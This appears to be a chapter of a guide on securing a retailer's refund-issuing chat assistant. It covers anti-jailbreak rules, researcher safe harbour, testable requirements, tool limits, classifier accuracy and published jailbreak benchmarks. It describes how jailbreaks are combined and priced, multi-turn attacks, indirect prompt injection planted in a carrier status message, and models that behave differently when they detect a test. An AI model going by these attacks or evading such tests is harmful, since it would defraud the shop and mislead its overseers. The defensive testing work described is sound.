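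Strict wording is easy to apply because Larkfield only has to show what happened, but it also covers people who broke the rule unintentionally. If the company then punishes only some of them, it is using its discretion rather than its rule. Customers should not have to rely on the argument that "circumventing" already implies a purpose.

A rule based on harmful intent is kinder but much harder to apply. An employee reading a transcript can see that someone persisted, but rarely why, and anyone caught can claim to have been curious, often truthfully. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of chatbot users, found 168 men and 60 women who had jailbroken one. Entertainment, the motive stressed in earlier work, was one of three reasons that were about equally common. People who knew more about chatbots were more likely to have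 jailbroken one.

The middle column seems the best basis for Larkfield's rule:

> Do not trick or manipulate the assistant into doing something you know it must not do. You may always dispute a refusal, ask the assistant to check again or ask to speak to an employee.

The notice in the chat window, or an earlier refusal, is evidence of what the customer knew. Some guilty people will escape sanction under this wording. This matters less than it seems, because Larkfield needs proof of intent only to impose a sanction, not to end a conversation, correct a mistaken payment where the law allows, or repair the weakness. Motive can then affect how severe the sanction is, so a customer who wanted an amusing insult gets only a warning.

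This wording does nothing for the security researcher, who bypasses the safeguard on purpose and knows it. Researchers need permission.

### Authorised testing and reports of weaknesses

Larkfield can give its own testers written permission, together with any consent it needs from Orrin Labs. Giving outsiders permission is harder because Larkfield does not know in advance who they are.

HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with outside security researchers, offers a standard statement for this purpose. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the AI version covers attempts to bypass safety measures and probing for unintended output. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith research as authorised, not to take legal action, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers who face claims from third parties. According to the launch announcement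 (HackerOne, 2026), the promise covers only AI systems that the organisation owns or controls. Larkfield could therefore, with Tessel's agreement, permit attempts on the refund conditions and the look-up tool, but it could not permit anyone to extract malware from Orrin Labs' model.

The rules should define good faith and say who judges it. HackerOne holds that the organisation should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, that the two sides should turn to common practice if they disagree, and that no organisation should withdraw the protection afterwards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts more of the burden on researchers, who would have to show in a dispute that they had met the stated conditions. It also points out that developers can publish testing permissions, a channel for reports and a promise not to retaliate without waiting for a law. A retailer can do the same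 on one page. HackerOne has a commercial interest in wide adoption, but a statement of this kind costs little, and Larkfield could write its own.

HackerOne's definition requires researchers to avoid harm to individuals or the public. IBM's *Safe Harbor Policy* (2025) adds harm to IBM itself. The difference matters especially for an assistant that pays out money, because under HackerOne's wording a researcher who keeps a 45-euro refund has arguably harmed neither group. Larkfield should ask researchers to use their own accounts, stop once they have shown the weakness, return any money and leave other customers' records alone.

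The reporting channel must also accept reports that do not look like security flaws. OpenAI bans unsolicited testing, but in March 2026 it opened a public programme that rewards reports of abuse and safety risks even when they do not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). If a customer reports that the assistant promised a 60-day return period, Larkfield wants to know, but without this rule an IT department might close the report as outside its remit.

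### Monitoring, sanctions, appeal and review

Customers should know before they type that Larkfield records conversations and tool calls, that it checks them for attempts to get around the rules, and that Tessel and Orrin Labs may see them too. According to ConductAtlas, Walmart's notice warns customers that their input may not stay confidential and that the company may use it to improve the AI features. A shopper would not learn from this that someone may review the conversation for misconduct.

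A supplier may require a further notice. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* includes Anthropic's terms for customers who use its models through Amazon's cloud. These terms require customers to tell users not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently. Target goes further, according to Futurism's *Damaged Goods*. It does not guarantee that its AI shopping agent will act as the customer intends, and it asks customers to review their orders regularly. If an assistant tells a customer that a refund is on its way, neither notice helps, because the customer has nothing to check the statement against. An automatic email from the order system would give them a way to check.

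Sanctions work best in steps. Writer's policy lets the company suspend or terminate an account if it believes the customer has violated the policy, and includes no lesser penalty and no appeal. That would be too blunt for a shop. Larkfield can warn a customer first, then withdraw the assistant and send requests to an employee, and close the account only for fraud or repeated manipulation. A customer who loses access to the assistant still has a claim if a lamp arrives broken. Appeals should go to an employee who had no part in the first decision and can read the whole conversation. For staff, the ordinary disciplinary procedure is enough.

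The last clause lists the events that reopen the rules:

- Orrin Labs replaces the model or changes its usage policy.
- Tessel adds a tool, or Larkfield raises the refund limit.
- Larkfield begins to use the assistant for something new, such as credit or product advice.
- A test or a live case exposes conduct that the rules do not cover.

The first event is easy to miss because, as TechTarget points out, a provider can change a policy on its own at any time, whereas both parties must agree to change a contract. OpenAI lets people sign up for notices of policy changes, and someone at Tessel or Larkfield should do so with whichever developer supplies the model.

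### Whether rules change behaviour

Acceptable-use rules will not stop somebody who means to defraud Larkfield, and enforcement has limits too. According to TechTarget, monitoring takes staff and skills that a company may lack, and human review delays the response.

This is why the refund limit belongs in code, but the rules serve other purposes. They define a violation, so that Larkfield's employees do not each decide for themselves whom to warn. They give customers notice, which makes a sanction much easier to defend. Testers also need a written refund rule before they can report that the assistant broke it, so each of the four conditions above can also serve as a test.

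It is unclear whether the rules also deter jailbreak attempts. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured this. The nearest field evidence comes from a very different and much graver setting. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026) examined about 20 million searches on a dark-web search engine, just over three million of which triggered a warning because they sought child sexual abuse material. The researchers randomly varied the warning from day to day. Every new message led more people to click through to help than a neutral one did, but the rate of banned searches did not detectably change when the new messages were introduced.

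People who make such searches are very different from shoppers, so the result may not carry over. But it suggests that notices are better at directing people elsewhere than at stopping them. When the assistant refuses a refund, a link to an employee may work better than a reminder of the rules.

Frequent reminders could backfire. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings for people using ChatGPT and Claude, cites earlier research showing that users paid less and less attention to repeated security warnings, and it recommends limiting redundant ones. Its participants were paid volunteers in the United States who could install a browser extension, and they were more confident with technology than a retailer's customers.

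Larkfield could gather better evidence itself by showing the bypass rule in the chat window on randomly chosen days and comparing the number of attempts in its logs with the other days.

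## Safety requirements that a test can show to be met or broken

A safety requirement states what the application must or must not do, precisely enough for a tester to check, and names the person responsible for the result. The four refund conditions let two managers agree on whether a particular refund was allowed. A safety requirement based on them also specifies how often the assistant may apply them wrongly, how hard a customer may have tried to get around them, and who has to act when the assistant fails a test.

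### The parts of a requirement

Suppose Larkfield's contract with Tessel merely required the assistant to "resist jailbreaks". Tessel could show that the assistant refused ten crude attempts, Larkfield could show one that worked, and the contract would not settle which of them was right. A usable requirement has six parts. For the rule that the assistant must not invent return terms, they might be:

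| Part | Requirement on return terms |
| --- | --- |
| Behaviour | The assistant never tells a customer that Larkfield accepts returns after 30 days |
| Attacker and access | A signed-in customer who can type messages and has read the system prompt |
| Attempts | 300 conversations of up to 20 messages, using 30 different approaches |
| Threshold | No false promise in any conversation |
| Evidence | Full transcripts, with the date and the versions of the model and system prompt |
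| Owner | Larkfield's head of customer service, who can stop a release |

A requirement should state what access the attacker has, because an assistant can withstand one kind of attacker and fail against another. In this requirement, the testers have read the system prompt, since it may leak. A stranger who plants text in a carrier's status message has different access, so Larkfield needs a separate requirement for that case.

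The number of attempts means little without a definition of an attempt. If one conversation in 50 ends in a false promise, the attack success rate is 2% when each conversation counts as an attempt. If each conversation has 20 messages and each message counts as an attempt, the rate is 0.1%, so a supplier that wants a low figure will count messages.

The evidence has to include the versions because a clean result in June does not cover the model that Orrin Labs substitutes in September. Each transcript also needs grading. A second language model can grade 300 conversations quickly, but an employee should reread a sample, including some that the grader passed.

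### Limits that hold after a jailbreak

The requirement on return terms covers what the model writes, and no test can prove that a model will never write a particular sentence. Other requirements cover the system around the model, including which tools it can call, how much it can spend, which actions need an employee's approval and what the logs record.

OWASP favours this second kind in its 2026 list of LLM risks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP thinks the most effective approach is to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and where its output may go. Prompt injection would not be among the ten risks if OWASP had ranked them by recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight it hard, so fewer successful attacks reach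 public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the danger.

The case for limiting what the system can do does not depend on that dispute. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, a security company that backs the project, says in the announcement by OWASP (2026) that expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly on the risk of excessive agency.

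OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces that risk to three causes: tools with functions the application does not need, tools with wider permissions than it needs, and actions that nobody checks independently. Larkfield's order look-up, which opens any customer's record, is an example of the second. Like David C, OWASP would limit each request to the user's permissions, and it would have the connected system, not the LLM, decide whether to allow the request.

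Larkfield could write these requirements on the system, each with its own test:

- Tool permissions: the look-up tool returns only the signed-in customer's orders. Testers bypass the model and send the tool other customers' order numbers directly.
- Spending limits: the refund tool pays a customer no more than 200 euros in total over 90 days. Testers request amounts on either side of the limit.
- Human approval: the tool pays a refund outside the conditions only after an employee approves it under a personal login. Testers try to get the payment without one.
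- Logging: every tool call appears in the log with the account, the time, the request and the result. Testers make 100 calls and look for 100 entries.

The first three requirements still hold after a jailbreak because a jailbreak changes only what the model requests. The code that approves or refuses each request does not read the conversation, so a customer's messages cannot change the rules it applies. Testers can therefore assume that the attacker fully controls the model, without working out how the attacker gained that control.

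This works only if the code takes its facts from places the attacker cannot write to. If Tessel let the model supply the customer's identity with each request, a customer could manipulate the model into supplying someone else's, and the code would open that person's orders. The identity therefore has to come from the login. Human approval has a similar weakness, because a manipulated model can write a convincing summary of a bad claim, so the employee also needs to see the order record and the photograph.

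Logging is weaker than the other three. OWASP groups it with rate limits (caps on how many actions the system carries out in a given time) as measures that can reduce the damage from excessive agency but do not prevent it. For example, logging a payment does not stop it, though someone who reads the log may stop the next one.

These limits do not prevent false statements, because the assistant can wrongly promise a 60-day return period without calling any tool. Larkfield therefore also needs requirements on what the assistant says, and it needs some statistics to test them.

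### What a clean test shows

Suppose each attempt to get a false promise succeeds with probability *p*. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 2%, a customer who tries 50 times has a chance of 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The same formula gives these figures:

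| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 10 attempts | In 50 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

A supplier that reports a 98% refusal rate is therefore describing an assistant that will probably give in to a patient customer.

Testers have to estimate *p* from the number of attempts that succeed. If none do, they can still set an upper bound on *p*. If *p* were 1%, the chance of 300 attempts in a row failing would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A tester who sees no successes in 300 attempts can therefore rule out rates above about 1% with the usual 95% confidence. For *n* attempts with no successes, the upper bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

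So the 300 clean conversations in Larkfield's requirement show at best that the assistant invents return terms in fewer than about 1% of such conversations, not that it never does. At a rate of 1%, a customer who tries 50 times still has a 39% chance of getting invented terms. If the assistant invented terms in one of the 300 conversations, the upper bound would rise to about 1.6%.

Larkfield can also work backwards from an acceptable risk. For a customer with 50 attempts to have no more than a 5% chance of success, *p* must be about 0.1% or lower, and showing that takes roughly 2,900 clean attempts. It may be easier to reduce *k*. If Tessel's code passes a customer to an employee after five refused requests, a 2% success rate gives him a chance of about 10% instead of 64%. The count must carry over from day to day, because a daily reset would give him 50 attempts within ten days.

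### Where the independence assumption fails

Both formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts are independent. Real attempts depart from these assumptions in both directions.

A customer who learns from each refusal succeeds more often than the formula predicts, and David C's observation that attackers usually refine their attacks suggests that this is the normal case. The formula overestimates the chances of a customer who keeps sending the same failed message. If 2% of approaches always work and the rest never do, trying 50 approaches picked at random gives the 64% chance of success in the table, but picking one at random and repeating it 50 times gives only a 2% chance.

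The same problem can spoil the test. Larkfield's requirement has testers hold 300 conversations using 30 approaches. If the approach alone decided the outcome, ten conversations using the same approach would give no more information than one, so the 300 would count as only 30 and the upper bound would be about 10%. Three hundred rewordings of a single approach would show almost nothing. When Tessel reports a clean test, Larkfield should ask how many different approaches the testers used.

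Customers' attempts also depend on one another. Once somebody posts a working approach on a forum, the success rate rises the same day for everybody who reads it. An average from an earlier test doesn't account for this, which is a good reason to limit refunds across the whole shop as well as per customer.

### How a written rule becomes a machine's boundary

A person reading a usage policy can interpret a general phrase, but a classifier has to allow or block each request. As a step between the policy and these decisions, Anthropic published four categories of cybersecurity requests for its Fable 5 model. In the table, "dual use" means that a capability helps both attackers and defenders.

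| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, moving stolen data out | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
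| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches | Allow, with some blocked by mistake |

Anthropic replaced a general ban with concrete examples, gave each group of examples a decision, and listed what the classifiers do not cover, such as cheating in games. Any deployer can do the same. Testers can then write requests for each group and check whether each result matches the intended decision.

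The third category contains most of what Anthropic calls the safety margin, the requests it knowingly blocks even though they are probably harmless. A request passes only if it looks very clearly safe. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models, but it gives no rate for wrongful blocks, so outsiders cannot tell how many more legitimate requests the wider margin blocks.

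A legitimate break-in test differs from a crime in who does it and with whose permission, and the text of a request establishes neither. Larkfield has the same problem with "My lamp arrived broken", because honest and dishonest customers type the same words. The order record and the photograph are better evidence than any classifier's output for the message.

The other difficulty is that the boundary changes over time. Anthropic's second category depends on what other widely available models can find, which changes as those models improve. Anthropic also expects to adjust its classifiers after real use. A set of test requests therefore needs a date, and somebody has to review the expected answers when the rule changes.

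### A limit on wrongful refusals

An assistant that refuses every refund will pass every test for wrongful refunds. A requirement to resist attacks therefore needs to be paired with one that limits how often the assistant refuses valid requests.

Suppose Larkfield has 10,000 conversations a month, and the customer tries to manipulate the assistant in 100 of them. A classifier catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900, which is 198 conversations. More than two-thirds of the 288 flagged conversations are then with customers who did nothing wrong, even though the classifier is right about 98% of the honest conversations.

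Suppose Tessel now widens the margin, so that the classifier catches five more of the 100, or 95 in total, but wrongly flags 5% of honest customers. That is 495 people, 297 more than before. This could be worthwhile for a model developer worried about ransomware, but at 45 euros a refund, Larkfield would save 225 euros and annoy another 297 customers.

To measure wrongful refusals, Larkfield can take 1,000 genuine claims from its records, remove the personal details, and have testers submit them to the assistant. Larkfield can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2% only if the assistant wrongly refuses at most 12. Twenty refusals would be exactly 2%, but a true rate of 2.5% could easily produce that result by chance. The claims should include difficult ones, such as those from customers who write angrily or in poor English, because a cautious classifier is likely to misread them.

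### Classifiers that read the deployer's own policy

Orrin Labs' classifiers do not cover Larkfield's terms, and Larkfield probably has too few examples of broken promises to train its own. With a newer type of classifier, a company writes its own policy and supplies it together with the text to check. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents a pair of downloadable models of this type and contrasts them with traditional classifiers, which learn a policy from many labelled examples and need retraining when it changes. Tessel could give gpt-oss-safeguard the rule "Flag any reply that promises a refund the order system has not confirmed" and edit that rule later without retraining the model.

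OpenAI's own measurements are a reason for caution. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the models received several policies at once and had to label each text correctly under all of them. The larger model did so for 46.3% of texts and the smaller for 43.6%. The ordinary models they were made from scored about 32%, and GPT-5, a much larger general model, scored 43.2% in its reasoning mode.

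Accuracy on a single policy is higher than these scores. If a classifier applied ten policies and got each one right 93% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all ten right for only about 48% of texts. OpenAI does not state how many policies the test included, so readers cannot calculate the accuracy on one policy from the 46.3% score.

Two older public tests come closer to measuring what Larkfield needs. Their results are F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that were correct with the share of violations that the classifier flagged. Both models scored 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set and between 79% and 80% on ToxicChat, a set of real questions to a chatbot. A score of 80% could mean that one flag in five is wrong and that the classifier misses one violation in five. In a shop where manipulation is rarer than harmful texts are in those sets, a larger share of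 the flags would be wrong, as in the example of the 198 honest customers.

The figures date from October 2025, and later models may do better. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform one that reasons from the policy, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. OpenAI's own service uses smaller, faster classifiers to select content for closer checking, and sometimes runs the slower check in the background so that the user does not wait. A background check can work well for refunds, because the tool can hold a payment for an hour until the check is complete. It works less well for a promise, because the customer has already read it.

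The classifier also reads text that an attacker wrote, so the attacker can try to manipulate it. When OpenAI's testers tried to trick the larger model into producing a phrase that its instructions forbade, it avoided the phrase 78.9% of the time, compared with 90.9% for the ordinary model it was built from. They tested it as a chatbot, a use that OpenAI advises against, so the result does not show how often an attacker could corrupt a label. It is still a reason not to make such a classifier the only barrier before a payment.

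The classifier outputs its reasoning, but OpenAI warns that this reasoning can contain invented material that does not match the policy. An employee who has to justify a sanction, such as a customer's loss of access, should therefore rely on the conversation and the rule rather than on the classifier's reasoning.

### What OWASP and AIUC-1 require

A deployer can take some of its requirements from OWASP's Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS), whose requirements a tester can mark as met or not met. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in twelve chapters, and a companion wiki has advice on how to check each one. OWASP's Top 10 explains risks and suggests remedies, such as granting each tool the fewest permissions it needs, but a tester cannot mark an application as passing or failing a risk such as "excessive agency".

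Each requirement is a numbered statement to verify, so a contract can cite it exactly. For example, v1.0-C9.4.3 requires that the credentials an AI agent uses to identify itself change on a defined schedule. OWASP advises writers to include the version because the numbers may change in later editions.

The standard has three levels. Level 1 is for every AI application, Level 2 for systems that face customers or process personal data, and Level 3 for critical infrastructure and similar targets. Larkfield's assistant belongs at Level 2.

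The standard's requirements for tools and actions come close to what Larkfield needs. *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Beard's summary for the consultancy LRQA, lists requirements for limits on how much an agent may do, circuit breakers that halt it when something goes wrong, human approval of high-impact actions, permission checks at each action, and a switch to shut the agent down.

The chapter on attacks is less specific. *C11 敵対的堅牢性と攻撃耐性 (Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance)*, a Japanese translation project's copy, keeps most of the English wording, though OWASP may have changed the chapter before the final version. At Level 1 the builder must keep a suite of jailbreak tests and run it on every model update or release. At Level 2 an automated evaluator must flag any rise in harmful content beyond "a defined threshold", and the builder must measure how often its checks on outside data flag harmless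 input. The chapter sets neither the threshold nor the number of attempts, so two suppliers with very different assistants could both comply.

A shop might want to meet two of the Level 3 requirements even if it isn't aiming for Level 3. One calls for attacks designed to defeat the defences in place. Larkfield's customers will do a simple version of this when they rephrase a refused request. The other calls for a check on whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test. If it does, 300 trials without a failure are not evidence of how it behaves with real customers, whatever failure rate is calculated from them.

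AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents. It has over 50 safeguards in six domains, with quarterly testing by outsiders and annual certification, according to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the consortium behind the standard. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says the security domain includes safeguards against prompt injection and jailbreak attempts.

Two of the controls address the same things as Larkfield's requirements. According to Aguardic, which sells software for meeting the standard, B006 requires that agents perform only authorised actions within defined boundaries, and B001 requires third parties to run adversarial tests at defined intervals. *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?*, a page for an open-source test tool, also lists D003, which restricts unsafe tool calls. A supplier could run such a tool before the audit, but the supplier's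 own results would not replace the third-party tests. BSI, the British standards company, audits the organisation's policies, processes and operational controls for the certificate.

AIUC-1 differs from OWASP's standard mainly in using an outside tester, whereas any company can apply OWASP's standard to itself. Larkfield has no security specialists, so an independent result is worth more to it than Tessel's assurance. But a certificate for Tessel's agent would not necessarily cover Larkfield's refund conditions, and Orrin Labs could replace the model the day after a quarterly test. Several of the companies that promote AIUC-1 also sell tests, software or audits for it. Larkfield should ask Tessel for the test report itself, with the number of attempts, the approaches used and the tools that were connected.

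### The refund rule as two requirements

The model has to judge only one condition in Larkfield's refund rule, whether the customer's photograph shows damage, because code cannot check it. Code can check who bought the item, what it cost, earlier refunds, the carrier's record, the date of the complaint and whether the customer uploaded a photograph.

| Part | Requirement on the model | Requirement on the refund tool |
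| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour | The assistant requests a refund for damage only if the photograph shows damage to the item | The tool pays automatically only if the records meet every condition that code can check |
| Attacker and access | A signed-in customer who has read the system prompt and changes approach after each refusal | Someone who fully controls the requests that the model sends |
| Attempts | 300 conversations with at least 100 different approaches | Each limit, just inside and just outside, and several requests at once |
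| Threshold | At most 3 refunds without visible damage | No payment outside the conditions |
| Wrongful refusals | At most 12 in 1,000 genuine claims | None among the valid test cases |
| Evidence | Transcripts, photographs and version numbers | Automated test results and logs for every release |
| Owner | Larkfield's head of customer service | Tessel's head of engineering |

The testers also need to be told that a refund paid on a photograph of somebody else's broken lamp does not count as a failure for the model. Larkfield may still want to know how often such claims succeed, since this shows how much a dishonest customer can get without manipulating the model.

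Testing the tool requires no statistics of this kind because its code always gives the same answer for the same request and records. If a customer has received 155 euros in the past 90 days, a valid claim for 45 euros must go through and one for 46 euros must go to an employee. A complaint on day 14 passes, but one on day 15 does not. These tests have to run again whenever Tessel changes the code.

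Simultaneous requests are easy to overlook. If two requests for 150 euros arrive at the same moment, the tool may check the customer's total for both before recording either, and so pay out 300 euros. Tessel can prevent this by making the tool reserve the amount before it pays.

The looser threshold for the model, three failures in 300, is defensible only because of the tool's limit in the second column. Three failures are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.6%, and at that rate a persistent customer would probably succeed eventually. But he could not collect more than 200 euros in 90 days, even if he controlled the assistant completely. Without the tool's limit, Larkfield would need a far stricter threshold and thousands of trials to show that the assistant met it.

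Even with the limit per customer, 200 customers who learn the same approach from a forum could together take 40,000 euros. Larkfield can add a daily ceiling on refunds for the whole shop, perhaps twice the total for an ordinary day, and send every claim above it to an employee. Someone could deliberately use up the ceiling and make honest customers wait until the next day, so testers should also check that claims above it reach an employee.

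## What security tests find and how severity is rated

Larkfield can check its refund rule only on the finished assistant. Much of the public evidence about jailbreaks comes from tests of models without a retailer's system prompt, refund tool or order records. Larkfield needs both kinds of result when it chooses a supplier, because a model with strong safeguards against malware can still issue improper refunds.

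### Testing a model and testing an application

In a model test, researchers send requests straight to the developer's API and grade the answers. The requests are usually for help that no developer wants its model to give, such as with weapons or malware. Every model gets the same requests, so buyers can compare the results. The test doesn't cover anything Tessel and Larkfield have added. The researchers don't know that Larkfield's return period is 30 days, so they would not notice if the model promised 60. The model they test also has no refund tool, so it cannot issue refunds.

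In an application test, the testers act as customers while the system prompt, tools and rules are all running. They can find, for example, that the assistant refunded 45 euros for an intact lamp. But 300 conversations about refunds don't show whether the assistant would write malware, or whether another supplier's assistant would do better. The results also apply only to the combination of parts tested. When the assistant refuses a request, the testers may not know whether the model's training, Orrin Labs' classifiers or Larkfield's system prompt caused the refusal, and a change to any of the three could make the assistant comply.

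Larkfield can use published model tests to judge how likely its assistant is to produce forbidden content and to rule out a badly defended model before paying for its own tests. Published tests are a poor guide to how the assistant will handle refunds.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a whole domain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's comparison of four leading models, describes a method for measuring what it costs to find one.

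The researchers collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. More than 100 million combinations are possible, so they tested a sample of 1,500. The software drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. The researchers tried each combination on requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and with cyberattacks.

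Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so weak ones dropped out early. Each combination first faced eight requests per domain and stayed in if it succeeded on at least four. The survivors faced 24 new requests, again with a pass mark of half. Those that remained faced all 72 requests in the domain, and the researchers counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of them. These are the results from July 2026:

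| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

For the last two models, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives the cost as a statistical lower bound of $14,200. Zero successes in 1,000 random draws are compatible with a true success rate of about 0.3%, by the same rule that applied to Larkfield's 300 clean conversations. All the dollar figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

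Skill made a bigger difference than money. On Grok 4.5, about one in 16 random combinations was universal, compared with more than three in four of the expert's. Yet the expert mostly succeeded in the same places as the random search. Across the ten pairings of the two weaker models with a domain, the two methods' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Timm and colleagues infer that the expert improved attacks on weaknesses that a random search already exposes. For a small supplier like Tessel, a cheap automated test may therefore show where to spend an expert's time.

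A newer version of a model is not necessarily safer. Using expert attacks, the researchers found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains the newer version had about as many or more. Anyone who had approved an application on the older version would need to test it again.

The graders were also models, and their errors affect the counts. An answer counted as a successful attack only if three graders agreed that it complied, kept to the attacker's question and contained enough of the harmful detail. Human experts labelled 600 answers for comparison, and the automated verdict matched theirs in 89% of cases after a second look at the disagreements. It wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes.

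Those misses matter because an attack must register on 75% of requests to count as universal. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that really worked on 90% of requests would register on only about 69% and would not count. They cannot be spread quite evenly, because the graders missed 33% of real successes in biology. An even spread at that rate would have kept every attack below 75%, yet the researchers found ten universal attacks on Grok 4.3. The researchers argue that the errors do not change the ranking of the models, which is plausible given the size of the gaps between them. Still, a count of zero universal attacks means only that no attack met the graders' strict standard.

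### Why a pass proves less than a failure

FAR.AI published the leaderboard together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which calls on developers to withstand attacks that anyone can assemble from public material, using defences that other developers already use in their products. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, some components of these attacks can be found in about fifteen minutes with an ordinary web search. A model that fails the test therefore lacks a defence that was available to its developer.

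A pass proves much less than a failure, because the researchers left out adaptive attacks, in which software keeps changing its message according to the model's answers. They sent one message, sometimes with a few scripted follow-ups, and gave the models no tools. They describe the results as a snapshot of two weeks in the summer of 2026.

AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that passed FAR.AI's test. That test covered only a sample of fairly simple attacks, so its result of zero is consistent with the jailbreak but doesn't guarantee that the model resists other attacks.

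The researchers also did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, so a confident but wrong recipe for an explosive could count as a success. Earlier research had found that jailbroken models give worse answers than they otherwise would, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this loss of quality disappears as models become more capable.

### Attackers who keep going

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes a test by Cisco, which sells network and security products. The test compared single-message attacks with attacks that continue over a conversation, and covered 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Cisco's team sent about 30,000 single messages and made nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks.

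Most models were easier to jailbreak in a conversation than with a single message. Attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with single messages and 73% of the time in longer exchanges. The success rate rose from a few percent to nearly 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from a few percent to between 11% and 16% for Anthropic's models. Amazon's three models resisted attacks better in conversation. One of them, Nova 2 Lite, had a relatively high rate for single messages but the lowest of all in conversation, at about 8%. Since the two tests rank models differently, a buyer cannot estimate one result from the other. Larkfield's customers hold conversations, so Larkfield should ask for the conversation result.

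Cisco measured how often attacks succeeded, whereas FAR.AI looked for a single technique that works nearly every time across a domain. An attacker can sometimes succeed without such a technique, so a 13% success rate for one of Anthropic's models would not conflict with FAR.AI's zero for another.

The same model's resistance to attack can also vary greatly with how the builder sets it up. In Cisco's tests, 88% of the longer attacks succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast in its default mode. The rate fell by more than 40 percentage points with reasoning mode on, which makes the model work through a problem before answering. Timm and colleagues used high reasoning levels in the decisive stages of their tests so that the models would be near their most robust. But reasoning takes time and costs money, and Tessel might well turn it down for a shop's chat window. Larkfield would then be running the model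 in a less robust setup than the one in the published table.

The AI security company Gray Swan publishes more recent results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which it updates as new models appear. In early December 2026, the tracker put the chance that a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. Even at 1.4% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is about 50%, if the attempts are independent.

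Gray Swan also runs public contests, and the results show how unevenly skill is distributed. In the one it held from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model's rules 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of messages. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 successes each. Larkfield should expect a similar pattern on a smaller scale, with most shoppers who try to manipulate the assistant failing and a few succeeding repeatedly.

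The test closest to a shop assistant's situation covers indirect prompt injection, such as the text planted in the parcel carrier's status message. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often attackers took control of Gray Swan's test agents within 15 attempts. The rate was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an openly downloadable model from Nvidia. Because they allow 15 attempts, these rates are not comparable with single-attempt rates.

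Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told reporters that companies that host a downloadable model on their own systems want to know that it is reasonably well behaved by default. Because results range from 2% to 94% across models, the choice of model is one of Tessel's more important security decisions. Nvidia's model came last, although Gray Swan developed a dozen other benchmarks with Nvidia.

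MLCommons, an industry body that publishes benchmarks for AI, grades each system twice by the same standard in its jailbreak benchmark, once with ordinary harmful requests and once with jailbreak attempts. It calls the difference the "Resilience Gap". In version 0.5 of the benchmark, 35 of 39 systems received a lower grade under attack. A small gap doesn't always mean that a system resists jailbreaks, because a system that already answers most harmful requests has little room to get worse, so a buyer should look at the grade under attack first.

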